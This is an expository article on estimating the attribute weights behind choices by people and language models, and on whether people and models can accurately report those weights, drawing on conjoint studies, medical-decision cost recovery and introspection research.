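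In such games, a model can predict choices partly without using the rewards, because earlier choices already show which machine has been paying well. Similarly, a regression on real flat listings can use size in place of rent because the two are correlated, which isn't possible in a study that draws their levels independently. It is safer to test the weights by changing the questions and asking the chooser again than by changing only the inputs to the regression.

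The weights give a precise prediction for each change. In the first section's pair, low rent contributes 2 points in favour of flat A, size 1.5 in favour of B and quiet 1 in favour of B. Giving both flats the same level of an attribute cancels its contribution:

| Change to the question | Weighted sum for A minus B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 38% |
| Same rent | −2.5 | 8% |
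| Same size | 1 | 73% |
| Same noise level | 0.5 | 62% |

Equalizing the sizes makes A the more likely choice, but so does equalizing the noise levels. A reversal therefore shows that an attribute was necessary for B's lead, but not that it was the only reason for it.

Counting changed answers is a poor way to measure the effect. Asking the original question and the equal-size question once each gives different answers 56 per cent of the time, but asking the original question twice already gives different answers 47 per cent of the time. The effect is much clearer in the probability of A, which nearly doubles.

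Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9 per cent of the answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1 per cent, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing each edit with a harmless one that alters about as much text. They also recommend using the model's probabilities where possible, since counting changed answers misses a fall in an answer's probability from 95 to 85 per cent. Using this comparison, they still found a clear gender bias in a consistent direction when language models classified people's occupations from short biographies.

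Freedman and Toni altered their problems by either removing an attribute from both options or equalising it, which meant setting it to medium in both. For GPT-5-mini on drugs, altering attributes with larger weights changed more choices. The same was true of Ministral-3-14B on software, where equalising reliability, the attribute with the largest weight, changed 38.0 per cent of choices. For Qwen3-14B on policies, equalising effectiveness changed 46.0 per cent, and the ranking by effect matched the ranking by weight except that safety and compliance, whose weights were nearly equal, swapped places.

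The most informative cases are the 314 in which the named attribute and the driver differed. Removing the driver changed 59.2 per cent of the choices, while removing the named attribute changed 36.0 per cent. Setting the attribute to medium in both options instead changed 59.6 per cent for the driver and 30.6 per cent for the named attribute. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because the models' choices varied between versions of the same problem without such edits. But that variation affects the results for both attributes, so it can't easily explain a difference of 23 to 29 points between them.

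The result supports using the regression to identify which attributes affect a choice, and in these cases it was a better guide than the model's own answer. But the regression also defines the driver, as the attribute with the largest estimated contribution to the chosen side, so removing the driver should reverse the choice most often if the regression is roughly right. The test confirms this prediction but doesn't show that one attribute was "the real reason" for the choice. In 36 per cent of the cases, removing the named attribute also changed the choice, and both attributes may have been necessary.

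### Recovering costs from medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues extended these tests to decisions under uncertainty, where a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. They described patients to four language models, which could diagnose or rule out structural heart disease, diabetes, fever or colic, or defer. In a separate question, each model estimated the probability $p$ that the patient had the condition. The expected costs of the three decisions are

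$$\text{diagnose: } c_{FP}(1-p), \qquad \text{rule out: } c_{FN}\,p, \qquad \text{defer: } c_{\text{defer}}$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing the condition and $c_{\text{defer}}$ the cost of deferring. With costs of 1, 4 and 0.5 and a probability of 30 per cent, the expected costs are 0.7, 1.2 and 0.5, so the best decision is to defer. At 10 per cent it is to rule the condition out, and at 60 per cent it is to diagnose it. A multinomial logit finds the costs that best explain the decisions, given the stated probabilities.

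Yamin and colleagues then counted how often each decision was the cheapest one under those costs and probabilities. They repeated this after adding to the prompt the model's own probability estimate, a reference probability calculated from patient data or a clinical model, or a set of costs to follow. The first column below uses the costs that the model reported when asked, and the others use costs estimated from its decisions:

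| | Reported costs | Plain prompt | Own probability added | Reference probability added | Costs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 73.7% |

The estimated costs describe the decisions much better than the reported ones. But the scores come from the same decisions that produced the estimates, so they measure fit rather than prediction. They also lack a simple baseline for comparison. With the plain prompt, some models deferred almost every time in some of the medical areas. In those cases, a deferral cost near zero and the rule "always defer" both fit nearly every decision.

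The recovered costs depend on the stated probabilities, a problem that Helzner's simulations exposed. If a model with no option to defer switches from ruling out to diagnosing when its stated probability reaches 20 per cent, the estimated cost of missing the condition is four times that of a false alarm. If the model was acting on a probability of 33 per cent at that point, the true ratio is two. Yamin and colleagues added random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent on average, and the typical cost ratio with the plain prompt changed by at most 2.5 per cent. Averaging five probability estimates per patient also made little difference. These checks address random errors in the stated probabilities, but not a consistent tendency to state probabilities lower than those the model acts on.

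In their strongest test, the researchers predicted how much a model's losses would fall if it adopted new costs specified in the prompt but kept its beliefs. The predicted and actual reductions correlated at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers replaced the specified costs with costs estimated from the new decisions, which suggests that the models often followed the instructions only in part. The higher correlation is partly due to fitting, because the costs were estimated from the same decisions whose losses they were then used to explain.

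The prediction failed when the researchers supplied reference probabilities. If these had changed only the models' beliefs and not their costs, the predicted and actual reductions should have agreed, but they correlated at −0.26. Allowing the costs to change as well raised the correlation to 0.75. The models deferred less when the prompt included a probability, as if the cost of deferring had risen. Costs recovered from one prompt therefore may not stay the same when the prompt contains better information.

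### Effects on choices and claims about computation

If a researcher changes the displayed rent at random and the language model's choices change, the displayed rent caused the difference. This holds even if the regression is wrong, though the size of the effect depends on the other attributes, the wording and the prompt. The test measures the effect of the edited text, which may change more than the intended attribute. For example, changing "busy road" to "courtyard" implies less noise but may also suggest a garden.

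Claims about what happens inside the model require different evidence. One network could compute something like a weighted sum and another could estimate which flat a typical tenant would prefer, yet both could respond identically to every edit. Yamin and colleagues say their method describes observable behaviour, not the mechanisms behind it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) also distinguish between what in a prompt causes an answer and how the network produces it. In *Would this change your answer?*, they used an AI agent to find unexpected answers from language models and test explanations by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B described the range of a random number function wrongly in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts. The edit shows that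 the names caused most of the errors, but not how the network processed the names.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether looking inside a network helps predict the effect of such edits. They gave another AI agent three tools that turn a network's internal activity into readable descriptions. The agent's predictions were no more accurate with any of the tools than when it read the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. For one of the tools, the researchers checked cases where the edit did change the behaviour, and the descriptions stated that the feature caused it in only 0.6 per cent of them.

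## Comparing recovered weights with the weights a chooser reports

Asking a chooser how much rent, size and quiet matter takes one question, while estimating the weights from choices takes hundreds. If the answers were accurate, asking would also work for decisions that are too rare or too complicated to study with an experiment. A researcher who has recovered the weights can check the chooser's answers against them. Psychologists have made this comparison with people since the 1960s, and the results depend heavily on how they compared the two sets of weights.

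### How well people know their own weights

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for their reasons, they rely on theories about what would plausibly cause such a choice. In one study, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

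In the policy-capturing studies that Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed in 1971, participants made a long series of judgements and then gave numbers for how heavily they had weighted each cue. Researchers compared these numbers with regression weights and found mixed results. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that early studies of multi-attribute choice probably misjudged people's self-knowledge, because they assumed that everyone used a weighted sum. If someone chooses a flat by rent alone and says so, the report is accurate, but a regression may still give size some weight.

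Two recent studies used better methods and got different answers. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, had people make conjoint choices between homes and then divide 100 per cent among the attributes by how much each had influenced them. Morris and colleagues had people choose between homes to rent or between films, then asked how much each attribute had counted and which decision rule they had used.

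| | Cash and Oppenheimer | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per person | 14, each among three options | 100, each between two options |
| Attributes | 6 | 9 |
| Fitted rule | A sum of part-worths, with each person's estimates pulled towards the group's | A weighted sum or one of five simpler rules |
| What each correlation covers | One attribute, across people | One person, across attributes |
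| Average correlation for homes | 0.54 and 0.53 in two sessions | 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies |
| Average correlation elsewhere | 0.48 to 0.51 for jobs, dating and colleges; 0.39 for songs | 0.57 for films |

Part of the gap comes from the number of choices, since 14 choices give much rougher estimates of the weights than 100. Many of Morris and colleagues' participants also had an easier task because they used simpler rules. About half of those who chose between homes relied on a single attribute, so naming it was enough to get a correlation of 1. Excluding them lowers the averages to 0.75 and 0.82. Across the studies, a full weighted sum best described the choices of 40 per cent of people. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported which rule they had used, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance.

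These results don't directly contradict the stockings study. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes by name in a table and told people in advance to pay attention to how they were choosing. They did not ask about position, and they excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80 per cent of the time. People may know how they weigh rent against size without knowing that they favour the option on the right.

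To test whether people were only inferring their weights from their own choices, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by an average of 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers evidently knew something beyond the choices the observers saw. This could have been direct awareness of how they decided or memories of similar past choices. Morris and colleagues think memories are unlikely to account for the whole gap, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

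Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes. None of them predicted more than 0.80.

### Asking about the same thing

A reported weight can differ from a recovered one even when the chooser has made no mistake, because the two may refer to different ranges of an attribute. The recovered weight on rent applies only to the range of rents in the study, while a chooser asked "How important is rent?" may have a wider range in mind. With rents from 900 to 1,100, the flat chooser's recovered weights were 2, 2 and 1, but the chooser might still report 4, 2 and 1. The correlation between the two sets would then be 0.76.

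The question should therefore name the range: "How much did it matter whether the rent was 900 or 1,300, compared with whether the flat had 40 or 80 square metres?" It should also make clear whether the answer includes a direction. Someone who hates noise might give it a weight of 80 if asked about importance, or −80 if asked about preference. Morris and colleagues asked about direction separately, and reworded the question after the first study because people found it confusing.

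The same problem affects comparisons between the principles that language models state and the choices they make. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions on topics such as risk, fairness and morality, with ten paraphrases of each, and then gave them specific choices on the same themes. The share of answers that endorsed a principle differed from the share of choices that followed it by an average of 37 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 36 points for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues conclude that small changes in context can make a model choose against the principle it has just stated.

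Some of the questions don't support that conclusion. One asks whether people in general put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner, but in the matching choice the model plays a man called Peter and picks between two women. Another asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in one of the follow-up choices a self-driving car has to hit two people to save five. A chooser might give a death that the car causes three times the weight of a death that it fails to prevent. Sacrificing one person then counts as 3 against the 5 saved, and sacrificing two counts as 6. This chooser would accept the first and reject the second with the same weights. The averages also use absolute differences, so random variation in the answers can only increase them.

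More direct comparisons of the weights have given mixed results. In Freedman and Toni's study, the attribute that a model named as most important matched the driver found by regression 61 per cent of the time. In the hotel audit, rank correlations between stated reasons and actual effects ranged from 0.59 to 0.85.

### Which correlation to calculate

A researcher with several choosers can correlate reported and recovered weights in at least three ways, with very different results. Here are three invented tenants, who all care most about rent:

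| | Recovered (rent, size, quiet) | Reported (rent, size, quiet) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenant | 5, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.96 |
| Second tenant | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 1.00 |
| Third tenant | 3, 2, 1 | 5, 2, 1 | 0.96 |

For each tenant, the correlation between recovered and reported weights is nearly perfect, and pooling all nine pairs of weights gives a correlation of 0.75. But across the three tenants, the correlation for rent is −1, because the tenant who cares most about rent reports the lowest weight for it. The tenants know that rent matters more to them than quiet, which a stranger could have guessed, but they are wrong about how they differ from one another.

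Morris and colleagues computed their correlations within each person, so shared knowledge about homes can raise them. Their observers had the same knowledge, so the gap between choosers and observers is better evidence of self-knowledge than the correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 themselves. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one attribute at a time, which removes the effect of anything everyone has in common.

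A pooled correlation also depends on the overall size of each chooser's weights. If one tenant reports on a scale up to 10 and another on a scale up to 100, the pooled correlation falls even if both have the proportions exactly right. Recovered weights have a similar problem when the choices are separated, because the prior then determines their size. Rescaling each chooser's weights before pooling solves this.

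Correlations within a chooser are unaffected by the overall size of the weights, but also by a constant added to every weight. A report of 14, 12 and 11 therefore correlates perfectly with weights of 4, 2 and 1, although it implies that the three attributes count almost equally. One safeguard is to use the reported weights to predict choices. In Cash and Oppenheimer's first study, weights recovered from the first session predicted 83.6 per cent of choices among three homes in the second session, a day or two later, and weights reported in the first session predicted 81.5 per cent. Asking people for their weights was thus almost as accurate as fitting a model to 14 choices, although both sets of predictions used the conjoint data to work out which levels of each attribute the person preferred.

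### Correcting for unreliable measurements

Random error in either set of weights lowers the correlation between them, even if the chooser has perfect self-knowledge. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that is not random error, and researchers often estimate it by measuring twice and correlating the results. If the errors in the two sets of weights are independent,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{recovered}} \times \text{rel}_{\text{reported}}}$$

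If the two sets of weights have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the highest correlation to expect between them is $\sqrt{0.72}$, or about 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.60 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.71.

The correction can be large, as it is in Cash and Oppenheimer's data. The 239 people who returned for the second session made a fresh set of choices and reported their weights again. On average, the reported weights correlated at 0.76 between the two sessions, but the recovered weights correlated at only 0.47. With those reliabilities, the ceiling on the correlation between reported and recovered weights is about 0.60, and correcting the observed 0.54 for unreliability raises it to 0.90.

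That is probably too generous, because any real shift in people's preferences between the sessions lowers the 0.47 but doesn't affect a comparison of choices and reports from the same session. Cash and Oppenheimer believe that much of the unreliability comes from people's inconsistency rather than measurement error. They simulated people who applied their first-session preferences without mistakes in the second session, and the recovered weights correlated with the first-session weights at 0.75. But this compares an estimate with the known preferences that generated it, while the retest compares two estimates that both contain error. The equivalent figure for two estimates would be roughly 0.75 squared, or 0.56, which is not far above 0.47. Most of the unreliability may therefore come from having only 14 choices.

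Another of their simulations estimates the ceiling without the formula. They created artificial respondents who chose exactly as the reported weights implied, as people with perfect self-knowledge would. The average correlation was still only 0.59 to 0.65, depending on the type of decision, compared with 0.48 to 0.51 for real people. The difference was statistically significant only for homes.

When the chooser is a language model, the researcher has to measure reliability across different questions and different wordings of the request for weights, because repeating the same prompts at temperature 0 would give a misleadingly high reliability, close to 1.

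### Language models trained on known weights

Reported weights are hard to evaluate if they only reflect common sense. Because most people want large condos, a language model might both report that a buyer wants one and choose large condos for that buyer. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to have random preferences.

Each of the study's 100 settings had its own invented agent, such as Macbeth buying a condo, and options that differed on five attributes. For each agent, the researchers drew five target weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned both models on 50 choices per agent. Each training example showed two options and identified the one with the higher weighted sum as the agent's choice, but did not include the weights.

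The researchers first recovered each model's weights from 50 new choices per agent. They then asked for reports in separate conversations, so the model could not work out its weights by rereading its choices. The model saw pairs of options and stated how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, without giving its decision. The researchers averaged ten such reports per agent.

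Two further steps tested whether training could improve the reports. The researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the agents, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They also tested the models on 100 new agents for whom they had trained no preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. These are the correlations, pooled over all agents and attributes:

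| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target and recovered | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported and recovered | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reported by the original model, before any fine-tuning, and recovered | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported and recovered, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

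The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the recovered weights, so common sense cannot be the main source of the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. Training on choices alone somehow enabled the models to describe the preferences behind those choices. The descriptions were still rough, since even at a correlation of 0.54, the reported weights account for only 29 per cent of the variance in the recovered ones.

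The 0.84 in the first row may be below 1 because GPT-4o didn't learn the target weights exactly, because the regression didn't recover exactly what GPT-4o learned, or both. If GPT-4o had followed the targets without error and the attribute differences were normally distributed, averaging the differences between chosen and rejected options over 50 choices would give weights that correlate with the targets at about 0.94. The overall size of an agent's target weights also can't be recovered from choices without noise, which alone lowers the best possible pooled correlation to about 0.98. These two effects don't explain the whole shortfall from 1 to 0.84, so GPT-4o's learning was probably imperfect too.

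The 0.84 correlation between target and recovered weights also limits how much regression error can have lowered the 0.54 correlation between reported and recovered weights. If that error is random, 0.84 is the product of two correlations, one between the targets and what GPT-4o learned and one between what it learned and what the regression recovered. Since neither can exceed 1, both must be at least 0.84. Correcting for error in the recovered weights could therefore raise 0.54 to at most 0.54/0.84, or 0.64, so GPT-4o's reports were only moderately accurate even with the largest possible correction.

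When Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report their weights, they used the target weights as the correct answers instead of the recovered ones. A model's departures from the targets probably followed common sense, and they wanted to avoid rewarding the model for describing them. The improvement carried over to agents that the report training had not covered, and even to preferences that the models had not been trained to have.

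The last result is the most interesting for practical use and the hardest to interpret. When preferences are untrained, common sense can guide both the choices and the reported weights. Some of the gain may also come from learning how to use the scale, such as giving a negative number to a disliked attribute like noise. The models were also at a disadvantage, because each request for weights showed one pair of options without stating the range of each attribute, and for the new agents the models had no training examples from which to learn it. A test that gave the ranges and explained the signs to both versions of the model would show how much of the improvement came from better self-knowledge.

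Plunkett and colleagues describe the trained models' accuracy as similar to people's, citing the correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues reported for people. But the human figure is an average of correlations within each person, while the models' figures are pooled. The human participants had also just made the choices they were describing.

### When accurate reports appear

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models, which let them follow the reports during training and examine the network's internals. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 characters with random preferences, but never on reports. For each character, they recovered the weights from the model's token probabilities on 16 decisions and calculated the correlation between these weights and the average of 24 reports. They then averaged the correlations across characters.

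| Training step | Target and recovered weights | Recovered and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The researchers call the first correlation decision performance and the second faithfulness. At step 1,000 the model already chose much as the characters would, but its reports were nearly useless. By step 3,000 its reports had improved far more than its choices, which were only a little better. Error in the recovered weights can't explain the early gap, because by the same reasoning as before it could have lowered faithfulness only from about 0.30 to 0.25. How well a model has learned a set of preferences therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well it can describe them.

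Smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, also reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but their reports never became accurate. For two of them the correlation was negative, which nobody has explained. Google's Gemma-4 showed a similar pattern across sizes. Among 15 training runs, only those of the 31-billion-parameter version combined good decisions with a faithfulness of at least 0.8. In those runs, however, the choices and the reports improved together.

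All of these Qwen3 results come from answers without written reasoning. When Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter model reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. This was a single run, but it suggests some of the failures result from how the researchers asked for the weights. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025, so the exact correlations may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

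### Accurate reports without introspection

A model may report its weights correctly without examining how it decides, as Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Suppose researchers train a model on the flat chooser's decisions. Training might separately create a tendency to give rent a weight of 4 and a stored fact, "this person cares most about rent". A report based on the stored fact would be accurate, but it would stay the same if something later changed how the model chose.

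Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing, because the training causes the report without going through the decision process. Their concern applies to Plunkett's own experiment, which can't tell whether the training affected the report directly or through the decision process. It also applies to experiments that change the prompt. If a researcher adds that the tenant has lost their job, the model may choose cheaper flats and also say that rent matters more, but what it says need not depend on how it chooses.

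A report based on a stored fact may be enough for a researcher who wants to know how a model chooses in the situations it was trained for. Morris and Plunkett argue that such reports are more likely to fail in new situations, because training can't supply a fact for every situation, and that a report that depends on the decision process could remain accurate.

To rule out bypassing, an experimenter must change the model in a way that could affect its report only through the state the report describes. Morris and Plunkett found one experiment that seemed to do this, by Jack Lindsey. He added patterns of activity for particular concepts, such as text in capitals, to the network of Anthropic's Claude and asked whether it noticed anything. A pattern for capital letters has no obvious connection with the idea of an inserted thought, so it seemed unlikely to produce a "yes" directly. Morris and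 Plunkett later added a note that even this test might not avoid the problem. Nobody knows how to change an attribute weight inside a network, such as the weight on rent, without possibly changing other things.

Atkinson and colleagues tested whether the same parts of a network produce both the choice and the report. They took the Qwen3 model at steps 1,000 and 3,000 and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, on each version for one new character at a time, which gave 32 pairs of adapters. Both adapters in a pair made the character's choices well, but only the one built on the later version reported the weights accurately. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, and calculated the similarity between the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions, and 0 would mean that the patterns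 were unrelated.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The 95 per cent interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. The researchers also switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how well it did the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

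This is evidence that the accurate reports drew on some of the same stored information as the choices, so they are less likely to have come from a completely separate stored fact. However, every accurate reporter was built on the later version of the model and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, and the two versions may differ in other ways that affect the similarity. Comparing characters within the earlier version avoids this problem, and there the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38. The similarity scores of the two groups of adapters also overlapped, so the measure can't yet show whether an individual report is reliable.

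Using the same information for choices and reports is also not enough for introspection in the ordinary sense. A network could look up "rent: 4" to choose a flat and to answer a question about its preferences, without monitoring the choice as it happens. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter standard: a model introspects only if it can learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

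Morris and colleagues' use of observers suggests a way to apply something like that standard to attribute weights. The original, untrained GPT-4o controlled for common sense, but it had not seen the trained model's choices. A researcher could show those choices to a second language model, ask it to estimate the weights, and compare its accuracy with that of the trained model's own report. If the second model did just as well, its estimates would be equally useful, and the researcher would not need to assume that the trained model had special knowledge of itself.
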